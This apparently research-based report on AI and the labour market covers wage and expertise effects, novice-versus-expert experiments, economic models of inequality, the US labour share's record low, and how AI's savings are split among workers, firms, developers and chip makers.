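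PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) draws on Klein Teeselink and Carey's method to sort advertised jobs, and finds that AI lowers the expertise needed in about half of them, including medical secretaries and IT systems administrators, and raises it in about a quarter. According to Lewis Silkin's *2026 AI Global Jobs Barometer* (2026), a law firm's summary of the report, wage growth was 42% higher in the jobs where AI raises the expertise needed (for example, 2.8% a year rather than 2%). Those jobs were also growing twice as fast, although Autor and Thompson's argument implies that they should shrink relative to the others. Demand for this work may have grown enough to outweigh the smaller pool of qualified people.

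### Textbook knowledge and experience

Language models have made codified knowledge easy to get. This may also have made experienced workers' tacit knowledge more valuable, because someone still has to judge how the textbook answer applies to a particular case.

Davis's February 2026 Dallas Fed study, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, tests this with the experience premium, the extra pay experienced workers get over entrants in the same occupation. The median is 40%, but the premium is below 10% for ticket agents and fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. A high premium suggests that people learn much of the job only by doing it.

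The study found no overall link between exposure and wage growth after 2022, but the link varied with an occupation's experience premium. In an occupation with no premium, one standard deviation more exposure went with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. At the median premium, wage growth was 0.05 points lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 90th percentile of the premium, it was 0.2 points higher. The estimated difference rises linearly with the premium and reaches zero at a premium of just under 50%, so more exposure went with slightly slower wage growth in more than half of the occupations.

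The differences are small compared with the general rise in wage growth, which was 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend in these occupations. Davis is also more confident about the loss at the bottom than the gain at the top. The premium is only a rough measure of tacit knowledge, since an experienced lawyer may earn more partly by bringing in clients.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026), a later study of individual workers, found a similar pattern for most of a career. It used a large US household survey running to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5% more pay in the most exposed jobs. That return has since fallen by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs, which reduces the pay advantage of a four-year degree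 by roughly 2 percentage points.

The return to experience changed less uniformly. An extra year became worth 0.26 points more to someone three years into a career and 0.12 points less at twenty-five years, while at fifteen years its value did not clearly change. Together, these changes widened the pay gap between a new entrant and someone with ten years' experience by about 2%. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that long-serving staff lose out because part of what they know is how to use older tools and routines.

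If firms have become choosier about which beginners they hire, some of this reflects who holds the jobs rather than what experience is worth. The result for schooling is also disputed. Another 2026 paper, using the same survey, found that the return to education had risen. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think the way the survey records very high earnings can produce a false rise, because the survey doesn't report exact pay for 11.5% of workers in exposed jobs, compared with only 0.7% in other jobs.

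How long experience will protect workers depends on whether AI can learn tacit knowledge. Autor and Thompson argue that it can. Programmers had to spell out every rule for earlier software, whereas AI learns from examples and can pick up skills that nobody can put into words. If they are right, experienced workers' advantage may last only until AI has been trained on enough examples of their judgement.

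AI also creates a problem for training, because today's experts mostly learned their trade by doing routine work that AI now does. Davis expects firms to find that hiring graduates for this work is no longer profitable in the short run, although if every firm relied on people trained elsewhere, the supply of experienced people would eventually run out. Autor and Thompson point to apprenticeships, medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators as other ways for novices to gain experience, but trainees may have to pay for these themselves. If too few people train, experts will be scarcer and better paid in ten or fifteen years, unless AI can do their work by then.

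Even the beginners whom firms do hire may learn less. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals using AI. Experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and checked its output critically, while novices more often copied its answers and delegated to it. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to get less of the task done. The study is small, but it describes a conflict for employers, who want juniors to finish today's work and also to become good at it.

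### AI that works alone and AI that assists

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms in which less knowledgeable "workers" deal with problems as they come in and pass on the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems they can solve alone. Each request for help uses up a fraction h of the solver's time. A worker with knowledge z needs help with a share 1 − z of problems, so one solver can support

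n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If h is 0.5 and the workers solve 60% of problems alone, one solver can support five of them. If the solver can handle 90% of problems, the team solves 90% of what it takes on, where the five would have solved 60% by themselves. A better solver makes every worker more productive, and better workers let the solver support a larger team.

In the model, AI is a large supply of identical agents. In one version, the agents can work on problems by themselves as well as help people. In the other, they can answer workers' questions but cannot start a piece of work. The table shows how AI changes pay when people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h is 0.5, as Ide and Talamàs assume in their charts. The weak AI can solve 42.5% of problems and the strong AI 85%.

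| Share of problems the person can solve alone | Weak AI, works alone | Weak AI, only assists | Strong AI, works alone | Strong AI, only assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −25% | +19% | +19% | +138% |
| 50% | −20% | +2% | +3% | +36% |
| 85% | +47% | −5% | −15% | −9% |
| 100% | +27% | −1% | +27% | −21% |

A weak AI that works alone competes with junior staff. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can supervise cheap AI agents. As they switch to supervising AI, the remaining human workers have to rely on less knowledgeable help with problems they can't solve themselves. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks in which junior analysts were losing contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that used to involve the analysts.

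A strong AI that works alone helps the least knowledgeable workers, who can now get good advice cheaply. The most knowledgeable workers still gain by supervising it. People who know about as much as the AI lose, because its rental price sets their pay.

AI that can only assist people favours the least knowledgeable workers much more than AI that can work alone. It can't be used to earn money without a worker, and the model assumes there is more compute than people can use, so the price of AI falls to zero and workers keep the benefit. The 138% gain depends on that assumption. Experts can lose because advice they used to be paid for is now free. Total output is higher when AI can work alone, because otherwise some compute sits idle, so a rule limiting AI to assisting people would make pay more equal but reduce output.

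The model also assumes that there is more work than people and AI can do together, so nobody is unemployed. In an extension where there is more compute than the available work needs, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job. If AI could solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people would be worse off.

### What experiments find about novices and experts

Most early trials tested AI that assists workers, and novices usually gained most. Ide and Talamàs describe a customer-support centre where an AI assistant made less skilled staff much more productive and had little effect on experienced staff. In a 2023 trial by Noy and Zhang with 453 professionals, the weaker writers improved most. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) reviews similar results for programming. In one trial, AI made people 55.8% faster at a set task. In trials covering 4,867 developers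 at three firms, it raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, and novices gained most.

Experience did not always help people use these tools. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers working on mature codebases took about 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. That result, too, is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

Newer trials show that novices differ a lot from one another. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people but did not close it, partly because the two groups differed in how effectively they used the tool. Heavy use of AI was enough to do well on the task, but people who had also stayed engaged with the work did substantially better in a follow-up without AI.

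Anand and Idan (2026) had participants study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. The model raised average performance, but the gains were very uneven. They depended on skill at getting useful answers from the model and checking them, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted them. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse than they would have without AI.

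These trials measure output and do not forecast pay. If AI lets a novice do nearly what an expert does, many more people can do the job, which by Autor and Thompson's reasoning lowers the expert's pay. A trial also keeps every novice in the job, whereas a firm can hire fewer of them. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of US job postings which found that, after ChatGPT's release, adverts for entry-level office jobs fell markedly while adverts for executives rose. They conclude that firms already saw AI less as an assistant than as a junior colleague. That would explain how novices can gain most in trials and still find it harder to get hired.

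### How much more customers buy

When AI makes knowledge work cheaper, customers may buy more of it. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Demand is elastic if this number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

Suppose 100 analysts each write 10 reports a month, which sell for $800 each, and each analyst earns the full $8,000 a month. AI then doubles the number of reports an analyst can write and costs almost nothing. The table shows two extreme outcomes, one in which pay stays the same and the number of analysts changes, and one in which all 100 keep their jobs and pay changes.

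| | Before AI | Inelastic demand (0.5) | Elastic demand (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay stays at $8,000** | | | |
| Price of a report | $800 | $400 | $400 |
| Reports sold | 1,000 | 1,414 | 2,828 |
| Analysts employed | 100 | 71 | 141 |
| **All 100 analysts stay** | | | |
| Reports sold | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Price of a report | $800 | $200 | $504 |
| Monthly pay | $8,000 | $4,000 | $10,080 |

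With inelastic demand, either 29 analysts lose their jobs or everyone's pay halves. With elastic demand, the same technology creates 41 jobs or raises pay by 26%. In either case, the real outcome would be a mix of job and pay changes that depends on how easily people can move into and out of the occupation. The analysts would do worse if the AI were expensive, or if it wrote the reports without them.

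Demand is probably inelastic for work that people buy only because they have to, such as a yearly tax return. It may be elastic for software, since lower prices would let many firms commission programs they can't afford today. Demand can also become less elastic as customers get all they want.

Autor and Thompson's prediction about employment relies on elastic demand. Another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks, they acknowledge, is that businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, so they needed fewer clerks as each one worked faster. That alone would not explain why pay rose by 39%, since pay should fall in a job with too many workers. But if the least skilled clerks were the first to go, average pay would have risen anyway, so both explanations may be partly right.

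Computer systems design, the US industry that includes much of the country's contract programming, shows the same combination of fewer jobs and higher pay. According to Davis, employment there has fallen by 5% since late 2022 while average weekly pay has risen by 16.7%. In the whole economy, employment rose by 2.5% and pay by 7.5%. The industry's total wage bill grew by about 11%, against about 10% nationally. It would normally have grown more slowly than the national wage bill if demand for the industry's work were strongly inelastic, and faster if demand were strongly elastic. But technology firms were also reversing their pandemic hiring boom, which may have hidden an effect of AI in either direction.

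## Will manual and less educated workers gain ground on knowledge workers?

Less educated workers will probably gain ground on knowledge workers as long as AI improves faster at desk work than at physical work. Three economic models from 2025 and 2026 predict this. The pay advantage of US graduates has also shrunk since 2022, though AI probably explains only part of that. Less educated workers could gain ground without their real pay rising.

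### How technology came to favour graduates

The college premium is the extra pay that graduates earn over workers without a degree. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, explains its history as a race in which new technology raises demand for educated workers while schools and universities raise their supply. In the standard model,

growth of the premium = (growth of relative demand − growth of relative supply) / σ,

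where σ is the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers. Suppose σ is 2. If relative demand for graduates grows by 3% a year and relative supply by 2%, the premium widens by 0.5% a year.

In the nineteenth century, factories and large firms raised the pay of clerks relative to production workers because few young Americans could go to high school. High schools spread quickly from about 1910, and the gap shrank until 1960. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling at age 30 than those born in 1876. Schooling then grew only about a third as fast, while computers raised demand for college graduates, and the college premium climbed from 1980 to about 2015. Katz estimates that rising returns to education explain 75% of the increase in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33% of the increase between 2000 and 2023.

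The college wage premium stopped rising about seven years before ChatGPT appeared. Katz's model, which fits most of the past century, does not predict this. The economist Leila Bengali, in the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*, dates the plateau earlier, to 2000, and says it can't be attributed specifically to AI. She points to other changes, such as people without degrees becoming familiar with computers.

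Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer another explanation. New technologies require skilled workers at first, and fewer of them as the technologies age. Inventors produced new technologies unusually fast from the 1970s and more slowly from the 2000s. In their model, this pattern raises the skill premium by 32% and then starts to reverse the rise in the 2010s. If this explanation is right, AI could raise demand for graduates for some years before lowering it.

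The college wage premium has clearly fallen since 2022. Graduates earned about 87% more than other workers in 2022 and about 78% more in 2026 (0.626 and 0.575 on the logarithmic scale economists use), according to a second paper by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). Using the race formula in reverse, the paper infers that relative demand for graduates fell, the first sustained fall in a series that begins in 1914.

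Azar and colleagues link about 28% of the drop in graduates' pay advantage to AI. They estimate that by 2026 wages in a fully exposed occupation were about 8% lower than they would have been with no exposure, and graduates hold more of the exposed jobs. They do not present this link as causal, and the blog's author does not think AI is driving the pattern. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), the tight job market after the pandemic also narrowed the gap, with raises going mainly to people who changed jobs.

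### What two centuries of patents suggest about AI

In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 200 years of US innovation to see whether AI will favour educated workers as earlier technologies did. They had a language model describe the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, then converted these descriptions and the text of patents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They counted a task as exposed if its description closely matched the patents of its time, and compared each occupation's exposure with its later employment growth.

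Occupations with more exposed tasks tended to lose jobs, but the loss was smaller when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Automatic telephone exchanges took over nearly everything operators did, and employment of operators collapsed. A tool that fills in expense reports gives academic economists more time for research, so it may even raise demand for them.

The kind of task exposed to technology also mattered. Exposure of physical tasks was associated with job losses throughout. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with job growth until about the 1960s, then with job losses as computers began to replace office work. Exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people had no consistent link with employment. Over the twentieth century, technology shifted jobs towards occupations with better-educated workers, higher pay and more women.

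Liu and colleagues expect AI to reverse this because it mainly takes over cognitive tasks. Their projection assumes that AI replaces people in cognitive tasks that need little prior experience, and that its cost falls about 14% a year, as the cost of computer hardware did between 1984 and 2015. Under these assumptions, demand for the most educated occupations falls 0.65% a year relative to the least educated over the next decade, or about 6% in total. With a different measure of exposure to AI, the total is about 11%. Relative to middle-paid jobs, demand falls 0.85% a year for clerical and technical jobs, 0.59% for managers, and 0.29% for sales and professional jobs.

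This shift is slow, and it would be faster if the cost of AI fell more quickly than the cost of hardware. The projection also concerns shares of jobs, and Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) points out that the total number of blue-collar jobs may not grow at all.

### A model in which AI makes jobs easier

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, go further and estimate what happens to pay. Each worker in their model has five skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), scored from 1 to 7, and each task requires a certain level of each. Workers who meet the requirements lose nothing. If a worker falls short by d points in one skill, the model multiplies their productivity at the task by

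exp(−0.044 × d²).

A shortfall of one point costs about 4% of productivity, and a shortfall of three points costs 33%.

Every year, each worker chooses among 93 groups of occupations based on the pay, how much they would learn, how pleasant the work is, and the cost of switching, which is equivalent to 29% of a year's pay. People learn by doing tasks somewhat above their level. The price of each occupation's output adjusts until supply equals demand, and wages follow from those prices.

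AI can automate a task, augment it by making everyone faster by the same proportion, or simplify it. Simplification lowers the skill the task requires, which helps only people who fell short of the requirement. The table shows what happens to workers with different shortfalls when AI lowers a requirement by one point.

| Shortfall before AI | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
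| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 point | 96% | 100% | +4% |
| 2 points | 84% | 96% | +14% |
| 3 points | 67% | 84% | +25% |

Althoff and Reichardt asked language models to estimate what AI could do for each of 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves about 25% of the time an average task takes and can do 22% of tasks almost entirely by itself. The most common change in a skill requirement is a reduction of one point.

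Average pay then rises by 28% in the long run. The 90–10 ratio, which is pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th, falls by 24%, from about 3 to about 2.25. It falls by 13% in the slow scenario and 33% in the rapid one. The lowest-paid workers gain most, and pay at the 99th percentile hardly changes.

Augmentation and automation account for the predicted gain in average pay, but the predicted fall in inequality depends on simplification. Augmentation alone raises average pay by 22%, and automation alone raises it by 8%. Simplification alone lowers it by 3%, because people learn less from easier work. If AI only augmented and automated tasks, inequality would rise slightly.

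There is some evidence that simplification is happening. Novices gained most in many early trials of AI assistants. Althoff and Reichardt used Autor and Thompson's method to score the expertise in US job adverts by how specialised the wording is. By early 2026, the score had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations more in occupations where predicted simplification was one standard deviation higher. Before 2022, scores in these occupations had followed a similar trend to those in other occupations. Some of the change could come from employers using AI to write the adverts.

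### Which skills, degrees and jobs lose value

Verbal skill loses the most value in the model, while manual and mathematical skills keep most of theirs. Degrees in mechanics, engineering, cookery, cosmetology and architecture gain value relative to the average degree. Degrees in political science, religion, women's studies, sociology, philosophy and law lose value relative to it. The differences are modest, with returns to the most favoured subjects rising by 1.5 to 3 percentage points more than average.

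Levy Yeyati and colleagues also estimate that the value of schooling has fallen in occupations exposed to AI since 2022. They stress that AI can shrink the benefit of an extra year of education while raising the pay of educated people. Their finding that early experience has become more valuable fits less well with the idea that AI simplifies work, which should make experience matter less.

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, the occupations that grow most often see their relative pay fall. Architecture and engineering have some of the largest increases in employment and some of the largest falls in average pay. Simplification makes these jobs easier to enter, which lowers their relative pay, as it did for inventory clerks. The newcomers are also less skilled on average, which by itself lowers average pay. Building cleaning has the largest rise in average pay, while its employment falls as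 some cleaners move to jobs they could not get before.

Engineering degrees can therefore gain value while engineers' average pay falls. Althoff and Reichardt calculate the value of a degree from the skills it teaches, and engineering teaches manual and technical skills that keep their value fairly well across the whole economy. Students therefore can't use the ranking of degrees to predict pay in the matching professions.

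Automation has a different effect. Language models rated all 12 of a telemarketer's tasks as automatable, so employment in the group of occupations that includes telemarketers falls sharply. Relative pay in the group stays about the same because the people who leave find work elsewhere.

Radiology is a partial check on the model. About two-thirds of US radiology departments use AI. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of radiologists grew by 23% and their pay by 30%, compared with 10% and 37% for all workers. The model predicts this combination of faster job growth and slower pay growth for an occupation that AI simplifies. However, most of that period came before language models, and demand for scans may have grown for medical reasons.

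### What it costs to adopt AI

The 28% gain assumes that every worker uses AI and that adopting it is free. In an extension of the model, a firm adopts AI for a particular worker only if

(1 − c) × output with AI × labour share > output without AI,

where c is the share of output lost to training and reorganisation, and the labour share is what remains after paying for the automated tasks. Althoff and Reichardt estimate c from surveys of AI use at work in 2024, with education as a stand-in for ability to learn. It ranges from 28% for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly to 22% for the quarter who learn fastest. AI must therefore raise output by about 39%, after paying for automation, to be worth adopting for a worker in the slowest group. For the fastest group it must raise output by about 28%.

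With these costs, which average about a quarter of a worker's output, the gain in average pay shrinks from 28% to 0.3%, and firms do not adopt AI at all for some workers. The 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%. With average pay almost unchanged and the gap narrower, some better-paid workers probably earn less than they would without AI, because more people can now do their jobs and the price of their work falls.

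This result makes the prediction of narrower pay gaps look more reliable than the prediction of higher average pay. If the rest of the model is right, the true gain probably lies between 0.3% and 28%. Althoff and Reichardt regard 0.3% as conservative because adoption costs were estimated in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and should fall as tools improve and firms learn to use them. But the low estimate is still a reason not to treat 28% as a forecast for the next few years.

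### A second model with a smaller effect on inequality

Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle built a simpler model, which RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises. They start from an experiment in which AI made management consultants more productive, and scale the gain for other occupations according to their exposure to language models. Pay in each occupation depends on whether AI replaces workers or helps them, how much more customers buy as prices fall, and how easily people can change jobs.

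In this model, language models raise total real income by about 8.7%, and real wages rise in every occupation. Scientific technicians and administrative workers gain the least, and manual workers tend to gain more. The share of workers employed as scientific technicians falls by about 2.5%, while the share in mechanical and transport jobs rises by nearly 1.5%. People who did not finish high school gain about 9.3%, only slightly more than the average.

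| | Liu and colleagues | Althoff and Reichardt | Carpena and Galle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | Not estimated | 28% in pay, or 0.3% with adoption costs | 8.7% in real income |
| Effect on inequality | Demand for the most educated jobs falls 0.65% a year relative to the least educated | 90–10 ratio falls 24%, or 15% with adoption costs | High-school dropouts gain 9.3% |
| Why less educated workers gain ground | AI takes over cognitive tasks | AI makes skilled jobs easier to enter | AI mostly affects better-paid jobs |

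Carpena and Galle's model probably shows so little narrowing mainly because it has no simplification. Scientific work loses technicians in that model, but in Althoff and Reichardt's it is among the occupations that gain the most jobs, because simplification opens it to more people. The three models' results match only in their general direction, and all three assume that AI mostly affects cognitive work.

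The measured evidence is too mixed to choose between the three models. Apollo's study reported that the lowest-paid workers lost most from AI, the opposite of what they would all suggest, but its estimates for particular groups are unreliable.

### How far to trust the models

The results of both pay models depend on people moving between occupations. Althoff and Reichardt compared the moves in their model with real ones and found a correlation of 0.56 for moves between 22 broad groups of occupations, but only 0.20 for moves between 93 detailed groups. The model therefore predicts poorly which specific jobs people will move into. It also has no unemployment, so a clerk who loses a job always finds another. Carpena and Galle acknowledge that if moving were harder, AI's effects would be more unequal, and pay could fall in some occupations even as total income grew.

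In practice, workers often lose substantial earnings when their occupation shrinks. In a comment published with Liu and colleagues' paper, the economist William Kerr cites a Swedish study of occupations that declined between 1986 and 2013. Workers who started in these occupations earned about 5% less over their careers than similar people in other occupations. The lowest-paid workers in each declining occupation lost about 10%.

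The ratings of AI's abilities are another weak point, because they come from language models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' ratings of the skills that tasks require today look sound. When Althoff and Reichardt averaged them by occupation, their correlations with official US data were between 0.79 and 0.93. The ratings of how far AI will lower these requirements matter most, but they have been checked directly against human judgement only for economists' tasks. Two economists' average ratings of the skills needed with AI had a correlation of 0.68 with the models' ratings.

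The estimates of time saved are rough too. The language models estimated a 30% saving for nearly all programming work, while trials found results from a 19% slowdown to gains of more than 50%. The share of tasks that AI can automate ranges from 14% in the slow scenario to 37% in the rapid one. Given the agents of 2026, even the rapid scenario may underestimate how much AI can automate in some desk jobs. If AI automates tasks that it only simplifies in the model, less skilled workers would not get the jobs that simplification was supposed to open to them.

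Althoff and Reichardt estimate the value of each skill from a survey of Americans born around 1960, who took aptitude tests when they were young and whose careers they followed from age 25 to 2022. The estimates therefore reflect what employers paid for verbal or mathematical ability during the computer age, and people starting work now may face different rewards. The model also understates inequality before AI. Its 90–10 ratio is about 3, compared with 4 in the survey data, and the top 1% receive only 2% of pay instead of 5%, so its predictions are least reliable for the best-paid workers.

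All of the models assume that AI will remain largely unable to do physical work. Kerr agrees that AI will mostly affect well-paid jobs if it can do only cognitive work, but notes that firms are investing heavily in combining AI with robots. If they are combined, he writes, "all bets are off". A New York restaurant that opened in 2024 tried to run with three staff instead of the usual ten or more, using a robot arm to handle the food. The attempt failed, but cheaper and more capable robots could succeed and remove the advantage that manual workers have in these models. The models also assume that desk work is only partly automated. Full automation would send far more office workers looking for physical jobs.

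Finally, Althoff and Reichardt assume competitive markets. An employer with few rivals could hire less skilled people for newly simplified jobs and keep much of the gain. The model also leaves out licensing rules, which could stop these workers from getting those jobs. For example, a paralegal who can draft a contract as well as a lawyer still can't practise law.

The narrowing in these models also applies only to income from work. Liu and colleagues warn that if few households own the companies that profit from AI, income inequality could rise at the top even as the pay gap between graduates and other workers shrinks.

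## Who is receiving the gains from AI today: workers, owners or customers?

Owners of companies are getting most of the recent gains in the US economy. Workers' share of output is at a record low, and after-tax profits are at a record high as a share of GDP. AI probably accounts for only a small part of that shift so far. The clearest winners from AI are the firms that sell chips, computers and software.

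### Workers' share is at a record low

The best-known figures on the labour share come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release on businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of US output. The share in this series stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

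That figure is out of date because government statisticians revised five years of national accounts on 30 September. The Bureau's next two releases, which both cover the third quarter, report a new record low based on the revised data.

| Release | Quarter of 2026 | Labour share | Output per hour, change over a year | Real hourly pay, change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Second | 52.8% | +2.2% | −0.1% |
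| 5 November | Third | 53.0% | +2.1% | +1.0% |
| 8 December | Third | 52.7% | +2.4% | +0.7% |

The revision changed the pay figure most. In September, real hourly pay in the second quarter appeared to be 0.1% lower than a year earlier, but in the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of November it was 1.1% higher.

Workers' pay is therefore rising, but output per hour is growing more than three times as fast. Someone who cost an employer $40 an hour a year ago now costs about 28 cents an hour more after inflation. If pay had kept up with output per hour, the increase would have been 96 cents. Take-home pay may have grown more slowly, because the Bureau's figure also includes employers' spending on benefits and payroll taxes.

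The share is even lower in the Commerce Department's accounts, where employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure covers the whole economy, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, but leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes an estimate of those earnings by assuming that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. The level of the share depends on such choices, but both measures are at record lows.

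Neither measure deducts the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Chips and software need replacing much sooner than buildings, so as firms buy more of them, more of the income that does not go to workers pays for replacements instead of going to owners. The fall in the labour share may therefore overstate owners' gains. But corporate profits, which firms calculate after deducting that cost, are also at a record share of income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

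### Did AI cause the fall?

The labour share began to fall roughly two decades before ChatGPT, which suggests that AI is not the main cause. Roytburg reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, made a similar argument about productivity in September. Daco attributes the growth in output per hour to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring after the post-pandemic surge, and investment in equipment. In his account, AI's main effect so far has been to concentrate gains in fewer firms.

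The productivity figures mostly support his view. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but almost the same as the average since 1947. A technology that was already transforming the whole economy should have raised growth further above that average.

But Daco wrote before the third-quarter figures came out. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% that quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At nonfinancial companies, output per hour was 5.0% higher than a year earlier, and profit per unit of output was 18.7% higher. Quarterly productivity figures vary a lot, so it would take several more quarters like this to overturn his argument.

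Part of the past year's fall in the labour share comes from price changes that have little to do with AI. In the November figures, hourly pay rose by 4.5% over the year, while output per hour rose by 2.1% and the prices of what businesses produce rose by 4.1%. Together, these changes cut the labour share by about 1.7%, or nearly one percentage point. Consumer prices rose by about 3.5%, and the gap between the two price increases accounts for about a third of the cut. Oil is a plausible reason for the gap, since it pushed up inflation in the spring and summer, and expensive oil raises the profits of US producers without raising productivity.

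GDN Online attributes the longer decline to weaker unions, the move of well-paid factory jobs to low-cost countries, and automation. Market power may also have contributed, because a firm with few rivals can charge more than its costs justify, and the extra income goes to its owners.

The cause matters to workers because a fall in the labour share can accompany rising pay if automation is responsible, but simply costs workers money if market power is. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is still above the level that would make wages highest in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, including the United States, so further automation should raise pay. Real pay growth of 0.7% a year is compatible with either cause.

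The labour share can also fall because workers and sales move between firms. If a software company cuts staff but sells as much as before, and its former employees take lower-paid restaurant jobs, total pay falls relative to output. The share also falls when sales shift towards companies that need few workers for each dollar of revenue, as many of the largest technology companies do, even if nothing changes inside any company.

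Profits by industry suggest that there are several causes. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2019.

| Industry | Change in profits since 2019 |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | +590% |
| Computers and electronic products | +303% |
| Chemicals (largely drugs) | +292% |
| Information | +270% |
| Food processing | +47.5% |
| *US GDP, before adjusting for inflation* | *+53.5%* |

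AI spending can explain much of the rise in computers and electronics, and some of the rise in information, an industry that includes telecoms and film as well as software and cloud computing. It cannot explain the rise in oil or drugs.

Baker also reports that the after-tax profits of all companies rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2000, a poor year for profits, to 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026. About three-quarters of the rise came by the end of 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The rest came in less than two years, a much faster pace, and the AI boom may be part of the reason, along with oil.

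AI can lower the labour share in two ways. The familiar one is that AI takes over tasks and firms pay fewer people to do them. The second can happen even if no worker loses a task: when firms spend heavily on AI, money flows to the makers of chips and software, which pay out relatively little of their income as wages. The profit figures are better evidence for the second way than for the first.

### What European patents suggest

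In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) tried to separate AI's effect on the labour share from other influences. They related the labour share in more than 200 regions to the number of AI patents per worker. They adjusted for lasting differences between regions, events that affected all regions in the same year, and investment, research spending and output per worker.

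They report that each doubling of AI patenting was associated with a 0.5% to 1.6% lower labour share, but these figures are elasticities, so a doubling would lower it by about 0.3% to 1.1%. They estimate that AI lowered the labour share, which averaged 52%, by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. The US labour share fell by about three times the upper estimate in the past year.

The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, because AI patents were associated with a lower labour share, while patents in computing and telecommunications, and patents in general, were associated with a higher one. The labour share was also lower in regions where patenting was concentrated in a few technologies, but the effect of AI remained after accounting for this.

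Highly and moderately educated workers lost most, mainly through lower wages. Less educated workers also lost some pay, but a small rise in their employment partly made up for it. In a follow-up, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) found that AI lowered what employers spend on highly skilled workers, relative to low-skilled ones, by nearly 7% on average. About half of this drop came from wages and half from employment. The result fits the models in which manual workers gain relative to knowledge workers, although most of the drop came from regions in countries that specialise in AI.

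Patents show where people invent AI, which may be far from where firms use it. They also date from before 2018, so they give no evidence about language models.

### Where a dollar of AI value goes

Several groups can end up with the money AI saves. Suppose an insurer spends $100 on staff time for each claim. With AI it spends $40 on staff time, and running the AI takes $6 of computing. The insurer saves $60 before it pays for the AI. The table shows who gets the $60 in four extreme cases.

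| | Competition at every stage | Insurers have few rivals | One AI developer dominates | Chips are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, through lower premiums | $54 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The insurer, as profit | $0 | $54 | $0 | $0 |
| The AI developer and its specialists | $0 | $0 | $54 | $0 |
| Chip makers and data centres | $6 | $6 | $6 | $60 |

If AI developers compete, the price of the AI falls towards the $6 it costs to run. If insurers also compete, they have to pass the rest of the saving on to customers. A developer without serious rivals can charge almost the full $60, because the insurer has no cheaper way to get the work done. When chips are scarce, developers bid up the price of computing until chip makers and data centres take nearly all of the saving.

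Claims handlers lose $60 of work per claim in every column. Premiums fall only in the first column, so that is the only case where lower prices can bring in new business that would keep some of the handlers employed.

The actual split is a mixture of these cases, and the figures for 2026 are rough.

**Customers.** National accounts don't record why prices fall, so they can't show how much AI has saved customers. Overall prices are still rising quickly, and any savings from AI are too small to stop that. The computer boom of the 1990s gives some reason for hope. Daco points out that a few technology companies gained first, but cheaper software then raised productivity across the economy, and wage growth followed. The gains from AI may not spread on the same timetable.

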